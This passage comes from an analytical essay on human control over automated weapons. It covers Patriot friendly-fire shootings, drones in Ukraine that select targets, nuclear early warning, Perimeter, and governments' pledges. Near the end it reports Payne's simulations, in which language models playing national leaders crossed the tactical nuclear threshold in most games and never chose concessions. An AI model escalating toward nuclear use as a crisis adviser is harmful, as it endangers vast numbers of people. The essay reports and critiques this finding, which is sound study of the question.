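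This is a good reason not to apply the 18% or the 67% to soldiers, but it gives weaker support for expecting trained crews to catch nearly every error. The sonar operators were simulating their own job and still accepted about a quarter of the wrong cues, though they also knew that no ship was at risk.

Real operations also add pressures that short experiments leave out. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A crew may work with a good system for months before the system first fails seriously. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice favoured the automated settings before the fatal Patriot missile accidents of 2003.

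Orders can matter more than any of this, as with the reported blanket approval of Lavender's lists. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures require personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not a biased operator. With only 20 seconds per target, an officer with excellent judgment would do little better than a careless one.

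Armed forces could test whether their own crews check AI output. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting AI errors in exercises and recording whether operators report them. The exercises would also need correct warnings that look surprising, or operators could pass by rejecting everything. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the system was performing as well as expected. In the crisis simulation, participants who had seen the AI fail ignored its false warning, but the experiment did not test whether they would still have believed a true one.

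## Weapons that fire on their own estimate: Patriot missiles and drones in Ukraine

Officials say a person approved every missile launch in the strikes on Iran. Air defence systems can instead launch missiles automatically unless someone stops them. Crews can set the American Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, to work either way. Patriot missiles killed two British airmen and an American pilot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some drones in Ukraine allow less human control than Patriot, because nobody is in contact with them after launch to stop an attack.

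### How Patriot classifies and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station in the back of a truck, where two soldiers watch the radar picture. The radar detects and follows an object, producing a record of its movement called a track. Software compares the track with stored descriptions of how different threats fly. It also uses a radio exchange called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), in which the battery sends a query and a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The software then labels the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. This label is an estimate, but the crew sees it as a symbol on a screen.

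What Patriot does after labelling an object depends on its firing mode, as Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, often called manual, the label is advice to the crew, and the system does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the label is enough for the system to fire unless an operator stops it.

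The Army took the firing logic for automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make. Hawley calls the logic "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous cases poorly, and says it gives operators few chances to influence it. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode.

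Crews did use it in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud missiles. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came away confident and then reduced the training and experience of its crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about how the Army was using automation. Twelve years later, a specialist who had investigated the 2003 shootings told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

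### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and the navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot system's description of an anti-radiation missile. The crew of a nearby battery saw a symbol showing such a missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an IFF query, got no answer, and fired.

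The inquiry found that the battery's crew had followed the rules for self-defence, and it listed other failures. The stored description covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, so it was broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply. The battery could have used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture. They had also learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

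US Central Command's investigators blamed the misidentification on the transponder's failure and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A working transponder would have prevented the shooting, but it was a poor idea to rely so heavily on one. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war's first 30 days, and Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles. If transponders had failed on 1% of those flights, to use an invented figure, 410 friendly flights would have sent no reply, and about 98% of the objects that sent no reply would have been friendly aircraft.

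The battery's firing mode is uncertain. The British summary says that the crew launched the missile but does not name the mode. It cites "autonomous" operation as a cause, but the word there means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating procedure in the war as largely automatic, and Hawley's account implies that batteries were in automatic mode at the time. Either the crew authorised the mistaken shot, or the system fired by itself after they had a minute to stop it and did not.

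### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. They left the Patriot system in automatic mode but ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which agreed. Another battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Each unit's report made the others more confident. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a Texas television investigation that relies partly on unnamed sources, reports that the soldiers' screens showed a launch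 point in Iraq and a predicted impact on their position.

An officer at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted the battery to prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready was enough to fire it. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The pilot, 30-year-old Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

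According to Central Command's summary, the command centre instead ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's version seems more likely because the Army asked his laboratory to study the shootings, and Riggs's sources also described an order about launchers that set off an automated launch. The details may never be settled because none of the battalion's data recorders was working. If Hawley is right, a safeguard that commanders had added after the Tornado was shot down caused a person to fire the weapon unintentionally.

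The accounts also disagree about what the radar detected. Central Command concluded that operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley writes that radar interference created a track where there was no missile. In his account, the interceptor flew towards that false track, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18, which was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time". If so, the battery's crew may not have known that they had shot at an aircraft. The agreement between the batteries would have been weak evidence of a real missile if the same interference affected both.

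Riggs, who was embedded with a Patriot battalion before the invasion, had already seen false missile tracks appear repeatedly on its screens. A Patriot unit in Jordan had run into the same problem, but the Army did not tell units in Kuwait. Operators could check a track's speed to help tell a jet from a missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone did.

About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen showed the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they were further from the supposed target and had more time, so they checked the flight data and held fire. The next day, the officers of the battery that had killed White saw 15 missiles on their screen. They had authority to shoot but no longer trusted the system, and did nothing. Sources told Riggs that the tracks were probably friendly aircraft. A crew can therefore overrule Patriot successfully,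 but the first crew had extra time and the second had already killed White.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot had done well at its main task. According to the Defense Science Board, batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight definite successes and one probable. None of the nine caused damage or deaths.

Adding the two mistaken shootings to those nine engagements makes 11, of which two, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Two errors in 41,000 flights is a rate of one in 20,500. The two rates differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, about 1% of its engagements would have been wrong. The Defense Science Board therefore thought that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but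 was a poor match for this war, and it recommended giving operators more control.

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This would have made another mistaken shooting less likely, but Hawley says batteries often have too little time to get permission before they must fire at a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

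Hawley also doubts that putting a person in charge of an automatic system gives much protection. People are bad at watching for rare events. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers an automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". The Army changed its training so that crews practised questioning Patriot's labels, but he reported in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software.

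### When the crew is wrong

The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite kind of mistake on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from a nearby airport. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's combat system had recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and one linked it to a code used by military aircraft. The captain, who had only minutes to decide, believed that a fighter was attacking and approved the launch.

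The system had not labelled the aircraft an airliner, so the crew had no correct answer to overrule, but they misread largely correct data to fit the attack they expected. A rule to trust the machine, like the one the Patriot crews had learned to follow, would probably have saved the airliner.

More recent cases also make it hard to treat people as the reliable part of a weapons system. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and shot it down, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The crew then heard "Stop shooting at us" on the radio. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. In March 2026, during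 the war with Iran, three American F-15Es were lost to friendly fire over Kuwait, though all six aviators survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet, which would have had a pilot in the cockpit, is suspected of shooting them down.

### The case for automatic defence

A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about 60 kilometres in a minute. If a crew needs 20 seconds to examine each track, it can examine three in that minute, so if 12 missiles arrive together, nine will hit or pass before anyone has looked at them. Despite his criticisms, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against such an attack. He also warns that operators who distrust the system too much can stop it from doing its job.

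Mistakes also usually do less harm in missile defence than in bombing. A ballistic missile has nobody aboard, and shooting at a false track normally wastes an interceptor and harms no one. Failing to fire may let a warhead hit a barracks or a city. The threshold rule therefore justifies firing at a much lower probability than anyone should accept for bombing a house.

Limiting automatic fire to missiles protects aircraft only if the system can tell the two apart, and Patriot labelled both of the aircraft it fired on in 2003 as missiles. Better protection would come from making wrong labels less likely, which can be done without requiring soldiers to think faster. The British inquiry wanted the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles to match the weapons Iraq was known to have, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft.

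### What jamming does to a drone

Drones in Ukraine are becoming more autonomous mainly because their operators lose contact with them, whereas missile defence became automatic because people were too slow. An ordinary attack drone sends video to a pilot, who steers it by radio. Jamming, hills or distance can break the link, and most drones then drift off course or crash. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), adds that a single drone strike typically occupies three to six people. Drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, so both have a strong reason to reduce the number of people each strike requires.

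A designer has to decide in advance what the drone will do when it loses the pilot's signal. It can abandon the attack, continue towards a target that the pilot has already marked, or look for a target by itself. If it abandons the attack, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, so designers are under pressure to automate more of the decision. Both armies also avoid jamming by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable to carry the signal, though the cable limits range and can snag.

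When a drone loses its link to its operator, the operator can no longer approve or stop an attack. A Patriot crew can still stop an engagement in automatic mode, although it may have only seconds to do so. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that once a drone is jammed, only the instructions people gave before launch still matter in deciding who is liable.

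### Holding a target and choosing one

With a target lock, the pilot finds a truck on the screen and marks it. Software then tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the radio link fails over the last few hundred metres. The pilot has already judged that the truck is worth attacking, and the software does not have to classify it as a truck. The software can still make an identification error by switching to a similar truck parked alongside. Target locks are the only machine vision that either side had used on a large scale by August 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Drones with target locks fit the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons.

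To choose a target, a small computer on the drone runs an image-recognition model trained on pictures of, say, tanks and fuel containers. The model labels and scores the objects in each video frame, and the drone attacks if the score for a permitted label passes a threshold. No published account of the Ukrainian and Russian drones gives the threshold the drones used.

A drone repeats this test many times in a flight, so even a small error rate is dangerous. Suppose the model wrongly detects a target in one frame out of 10,000, and the drone searches for five minutes at 30 frames a second, or 9,000 frames in total. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false target is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^9,000, or about 59%. Designers can require a high score in many frames in a row, which removes momentary errors. This helps less when a farm tank looks like a fuel truck, because it will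 still look like one in the next frame.

Cost may also lower the threshold for attacking. A one-way drone is usually lost even if it finds no target, so holding back rarely saves its operators money. The only benefit is to spare whoever would have been hit by mistake, and an army may give that little weight when it believes that everyone in the search area is an enemy soldier.

Operation Spiderweb fell between holding a target and choosing one. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 drones from trucks parked near air bases deep inside Russia and damaged or destroyed bombers. Pilots controlled the drones remotely, but the SBU said afterwards that some had lost their signal and used AI to complete the mission, following a planned route and detonating at a designated target. People had chosen the bases and the aircraft, so the AI seems similar to an advanced target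 lock. But if a bomber had moved and the software had switched to another nearby, the software would have chosen the target. The SBU did not say in its statement whether the drones could do this.

### The evidence for drones that choose

The earliest reported case is a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), citing the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, reported in June that the test had taken place two years earlier, with drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* gives more of his account. Ten small drones flew to the front line in what he called "Terminator mode". Pilots later inspected the area with other drones and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

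Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats these deaths as established, whereas Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls the report unconfirmed. The caution seems right, because the public evidence is the word of one man whose industry benefits from such stories. His account is quite plausible, since the technology existed in 2024. But the inspection could show only what the drones hit, not whether the software had recognised the soldiers as targets or had aimed at the truck and killed them as well.

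If the drones did attack anything they found in the area, people decided little except where to send them. Kokhanovskyy described it that way: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Such an attack resembles laying a minefield, and it is safe for civilians only if none are in the area.

Russia's V2U is a one-way attack drone. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said the drone could search for and select targets by itself using an Nvidia computer. CSIS calls it "fully autonomous" but says in the same passage that nobody has fielded a drone autonomous from start to finish. Perhaps the V2U can choose a target but still needs people to plan its route and search area. Its capable computer and camera fit the Ukrainian description but do not prove that the software picked the target in any particular attack. There is no well-documented case of a V2U killing someone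 it had selected by itself.

The evidence is better for an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, although the drones used were Molniyas, which look like large model aeroplanes, rather than V2Us. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

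Meduza explains why Ukrainian investigators think the drones were autonomous. About six flew together without transmitting radio signals. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that killed the three people was not encrypted, and the investigators said it held images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. They believe an operator programmed it to fly to this petrol station, where it was supposed to find the propane tanks by itself.

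This account comes entirely from one New York Times investigation, which relied on officials and experts from Ukraine, a party to the war. The reporters saw two similar drones and photographed the computers inside them, and Nvidia confirmed what the computers were. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote *Defining Autonomy*, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. That judgment is reasonable, but the claim about who or what selected the target still depends on how the Ukrainians interpreted the code.

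Even if that reading is correct, a recognition error does not seem to have caused the deaths. The drone failed to avoid a building near the petrol station and exploded there before reaching the tanks. A remotely piloted drone could have hit the same building. People had also chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, where a correct hit on a propane tank could have killed more people than the crash did. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but they had selected the place as well.

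Both sides are still developing such weapons. According to Meduza, Ukraine said that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, while Ukrainian forces were testing systems that select targets in Russian-annexed Crimea. The work does not require a state laboratory. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had stopped a Russian group from using its coding tool, Claude Code, to write and test software for a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones (The Insider, *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation*, 2026).

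## Nuclear warning and nuclear launch

Firing a Patriot interceptor at a missile that isn't there usually wastes the interceptor, but launching nuclear missiles in response to a false alarm starts a nuclear war. The United States runs its nuclear forces through nuclear command, control and communications, a network of satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. The network has more than 200 components, according to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*.

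The nuclear command network has to detect an attack, help the president decide what to do, and carry the president's order to the weapons. An error at any of these stages could contribute to a mistaken launch, but governments' promises about human control mostly concern the decision and the order.

### AI in detection, advice and launch

Detection starts with satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and radars that track objects rising above the horizon. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) writes that existing early-warning systems use semi-automated technologies to detect and track possible launches. The Federation of American Scientists memo goes slightly further and states that American early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, though it does not name them.

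John Shanahan, a retired American general who led Project Maven in its early years, disagrees. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. Part of the disagreement may be about words, since some engineers would call a small program that sorts heat signatures AI and others would call it ordinary signal processing. The situation may also have changed. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described the integration of AI into nuclear systems as already under way.

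The clearest official statement on AI advice comes from General Anthony Cotton, then commander of American nuclear forces. He told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. This plan leaves open whether the software would sort reports or recommend a response.

AI can also influence a president without being part of the nuclear network. An image-recognition model might classify images as showing that an enemy's mobile missile launchers have left their garages. An analyst might then use a language model to summarise that finding with twenty other reports, and an adviser might read the summary aloud in the White House. Shanahan considers such indirect use almost certain and worries that the people who receive the information may not know that AI shaped it. He wants officials to disclose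 any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

No nuclear state has publicly said that it lets AI give or transmit a launch order. The closest known system is Perimeter, which Soviet engineers built in the 1980s, before modern AI.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow. The bunker received data from Oko, a new group of satellites that watched American missile fields. Most of what is known about that night comes from interviews Petrov gave after the Soviet Union collapsed.

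A siren sounded and a screen showed the launch of one American missile. The computer gave this information its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors by telephone that it was a false alarm. The system then reported four more launches, one after another, and the message on the screen changed to a missile attack.

Specialists who examined the satellite's images saw no missile, but Petrov said the rules gave priority to the computer's output. Soviet radars had also detected nothing, but this proved little because a missile launched from the United States would not rise above their horizon for several more minutes. If Petrov had waited for the radars, Soviet leaders would have lost much of the half hour such a missile takes to arrive.

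Petrov stood by his judgment that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a country starting a nuclear war would fire hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew the satellite system was new and thought its builders had rushed it into service. He later said he had been no more than about 50% sure. No missiles landed. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had reached the satellite at an unusual angle and resembled rocket exhaust.

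Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war, though he is often credited with doing so. He could not launch anything, and several officials stood between his report and a decision by the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Any of them might have waited for radar confirmation. But if Petrov had reported a real attack, his report would have reached a government that already feared one, and those officials would have had only a few minutes to question it.

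His argument about numbers would not identify every false alarm. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack, the kind planners expected, because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers found the mistake by checking the satellites and radars directly and seeing no missiles. Counting missiles could also lead an officer to dismiss a real attack, since an enemy might begin with a handful of missiles aimed at the leadership.

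### How much one alarm proves

Petrov's scepticism has good support in arithmetic. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but raises one false alarm a year, and the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. Over 1,000 years it would produce about 1,000 false alarms and one true one. The probability that any given alarm is real is

0.001 / (1 + 0.001) ≈ 0.1%

The small number of missiles further lowers the chance of a real attack. If half of all false alarms show only a few missiles, but just one real attack in 50 would begin that way, a small launch is 25 times as common in false alarms as in real attacks. That chance then falls to about 1 in 25,000.

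Confirmation from a second sensor raises the probability of a real attack, though perhaps by less than a frightened official would assume. If a radar confirms 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000, its agreement with the satellite would raise the probability from 0.1% to about 50%. This holds only if the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons, which would not be the case if the same exercise data reached both.

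All of these results depend on the starting figure of 1 in 1,000, and a crisis changes it. Imagine leaders who believe there is a 10% chance of attack in the coming month. The system still averages one false alarm a year, or one-twelfth of an alarm a month. An alarm in that month would mean a real attack with probability

0.1 / (0.1 + 1/12) ≈ 55%

The leaders are more afraid, but the sensors are no better than before and the alarm may look identical. In 1983, the KGB's RYAN programme was sending Moscow reports that could add to such fear.

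Better software would help, but most peacetime alarms would still be false. If AI cut false alarms from one a year to one a decade, the chance that an alarm was real would rise only to about 1%. At one a century, it would be about 9%, and most officers on duty would never have seen a false alarm.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders worried about a decapitating strike, an attack that would kill them before they could order retaliation. In response, they built Perimeter, a system known in the West as the Dead Hand, which went on duty in 1985. The most detailed public account comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command systems and later described Perimeter to David Hoffman, the American journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand* (2009).

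In this account, Perimeter is normally dormant. In a crisis, the leadership can activate it, which gives a small crew in a deep bunker provisional authority to act. The crew then checks whether the activation order has arrived, whether contact with the military leadership has been lost, and whether nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet territory. A network of sensors detects explosions by measuring light, radiation, ground shaking and changes in air pressure. If all three conditions hold, the crew launches rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets fly across the country, they broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

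Accounts of Perimeter differ mainly on whether it needs a human crew to launch. Some describe it as fully automatic, with sensors that could start a nuclear retaliation by themselves. Yarynich said that planners had considered such a design and rejected it. His account is more credible because he knew the programme from the inside, but outsiders can't inspect the system, and it may have changed. It is also unclear whether the crew is allowed to refuse to launch once the three conditions hold. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. There is no public evidence that it uses modern AI.

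If the crew exists, Perimeter has a human in the loop. But the crew would have only sensor readings and the loss of telephone contact to go on, with little chance of checking what had happened outside the bunker. The most important judgment may be the leaders' earlier decision to turn the system on.

Yarynich saw Perimeter as a safeguard against false alarms. A leader who expects to lose the ability to retaliate must decide before the incoming missiles land. With Perimeter running, that leader can wait, because retaliation will follow even if the attack is real and kills everyone in the Kremlin.

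Under the threshold rule from the start of the targeting discussion, a leader who thinks launching on a false alarm is 1,000 times as bad as failing to launch before a real strike arrives has a launch threshold of 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. A leader who expects to be disarmed and considers the two mistakes equally bad has a threshold of 50%, which the crisis-time alarm above, at 55%, would exceed.

AI could make mistaken launches more likely even if it is not connected to a nuclear weapon. Shanahan and the Federation of American Scientists both warn about software that finds submarines and mobile launchers, the forces meant to survive a first strike. A country that expected to lose those forces would have a stronger reason to launch on warning of an attack.

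Automation may also appeal to states that want to make their nuclear threats more credible. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that backing a threat with an automated system can have this effect because people have less control. The Soviet Union gained no such credibility from Perimeter because it kept the system secret.

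### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries were fictional but loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

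In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them as verbal descriptions without numbers. Payne also added accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of being replaced with one up to three steps more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew what had happened.

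In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold Payne labels tactical nuclear use. Claude crossed it in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These figures seem to count every choice at or above that step on the ladder. Some higher steps, such as "Strategic Nuclear Threat", are threats rather than strikes, so the rate of actual nuclear use may have been somewhat lower.

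All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once. According to the paper's main text, in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident turned it into all-out war, though some footnotes describe these as GPT-5.2's own choices. In one of these two cases, GPT-5.2 had selected a series of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

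Eight of the 30 actions available to the models were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other reduced its level of escalation only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because only certain scenarios had deadlines. The finding still matters for testing models as crisis advisers, because a president who receives a missile warning has only minutes to decide, and a model that recommends restraint in an exercise without a deadline might not do so then.

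There are good reasons not to read the 95% as a forecast. With only 21 games, a few different choices would change the percentages noticeably. The rules also rewarded escalation, since the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The models played leaders based on written profiles, one of which described a dramatic risk-taker. No humans played the same games, so the study can't show that people would have been more careful. Payne does cite earlier work by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

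OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released much stronger models since these three. Newer models might be more restrained or simply better at winning. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, so the results apply mainly to the advice models give. Bad advice would still matter if leaders followed it, as some volunteers did in the earlier crisis experiment.

### What governments have promised

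Britain, France and the United States made the broadest written commitment in a 2022 working paper for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could cover warning and advice, but Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. An officer who reads an AI-written assessment and passes it on is arguably involved, so the promise does not clearly restrict such assessments.

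Shanahan reports that a draft of the US State Department's political declaration on military AI included similar language, recommending human control over actions that inform nuclear decisions as well as those that execute them. The published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, in a non-binding statement, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). Shanahan describes it as an agreement that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or executing a launch, which is a reasonable reading of its purpose but broader than its wording. The wording concerns the decision itself, and a leader who decides based on a false warning still controls that decision.

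Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025, which the Federation of American Scientists memo quotes, is a statement of policy on AI in strategic deterrence. Under it, AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's orders on nuclear weapons. This requirement applies after the president has decided. It would count against software that transmitted a launch order without human involvement, but it does not limit the information software may give the president beforehand.

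The results of the 2026 talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping are less clear. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Such a channel could let one side ask the other whether a strange warning was real, but it does not restrict how either side uses AI.

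Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A nuclear launch would surely count as a major operation, but Bessent's quoted remarks do not mention nuclear weapons.

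China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such military agreement. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not say that Trump agreed.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In it, they repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable for the dialogue and that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

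| Commitment | Form | What it covers | Warning and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | Written working paper | Human control and involvement in informing and executing nuclear decisions | Arguably covered, but the text does not mention AI |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Non-binding statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered |
| Section 1638, United States | Statement of policy in law | Human action in carrying out the president's decision | Not covered |
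| Trump and Xi, November 2026, in Bessent's account | Spoken report | Human involvement in military decisions or major operations | Unclear |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, in China's account | Written report of Xi's words | Human control of AI in general | Not mentioned |
| China, Russia and the United States, November 2026 | Written declaration | Dialogue on nuclear risks | Not mentioned, and neither is AI |

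Saltini and Pan noted in December 2024 that some nuclear states had made no explicit promise of human control, and they saw no simple way to verify the promises that others had made. Inspectors could in principle count missiles, but to verify a promise about software they would need access to highly secret computers, and the owners could change the software after the inspection.

The gap over warning and advice is probably deliberate. Governments want AI to help them process warning data and have little interest in banning it. They give up almost nothing by banning machines that launch nuclear weapons, since none of them has publicly said it wants to build one.

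### Would AI give leaders more time?

The Federation of American Scientists memo argues for using AI in early warning because it could process large amounts of satellite, radar and other intelligence faster than people can, giving decision-makers more time. If analysis took one minute instead of five, a president facing a missile with a 30-minute flight would gain four minutes. Those minutes would matter even more if the missile came from a nearby submarine, since it might arrive in ten or fifteen minutes.

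Faster software would not have removed the delay Petrov faced, because his radars could not see over the horizon. AI might have recognised that the glare on the clouds was not a rocket, if its developers had trained it on similar glare. But the angle of the light that night was unusual, and trained models tend to be least reliable in rare conditions. More satellites watching from different angles would have been a more reliable solution, and the Soviet Union later compared its readings with those of a satellite in another orbit.

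A nuclear command also has to use the time saved for checking. It might instead prepare more strike options, much as officials described using Maven's speed to produce more targets. Or planners might shorten the time allowed for the decision because the software makes that possible.

Shanahan's main objection is that AI may create false confidence. The danger of an accidental launch depends on how often false alarms occur and how likely leaders are to act on one:

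accidental launches per year = false alarms per year × chance of launching on a false alarm

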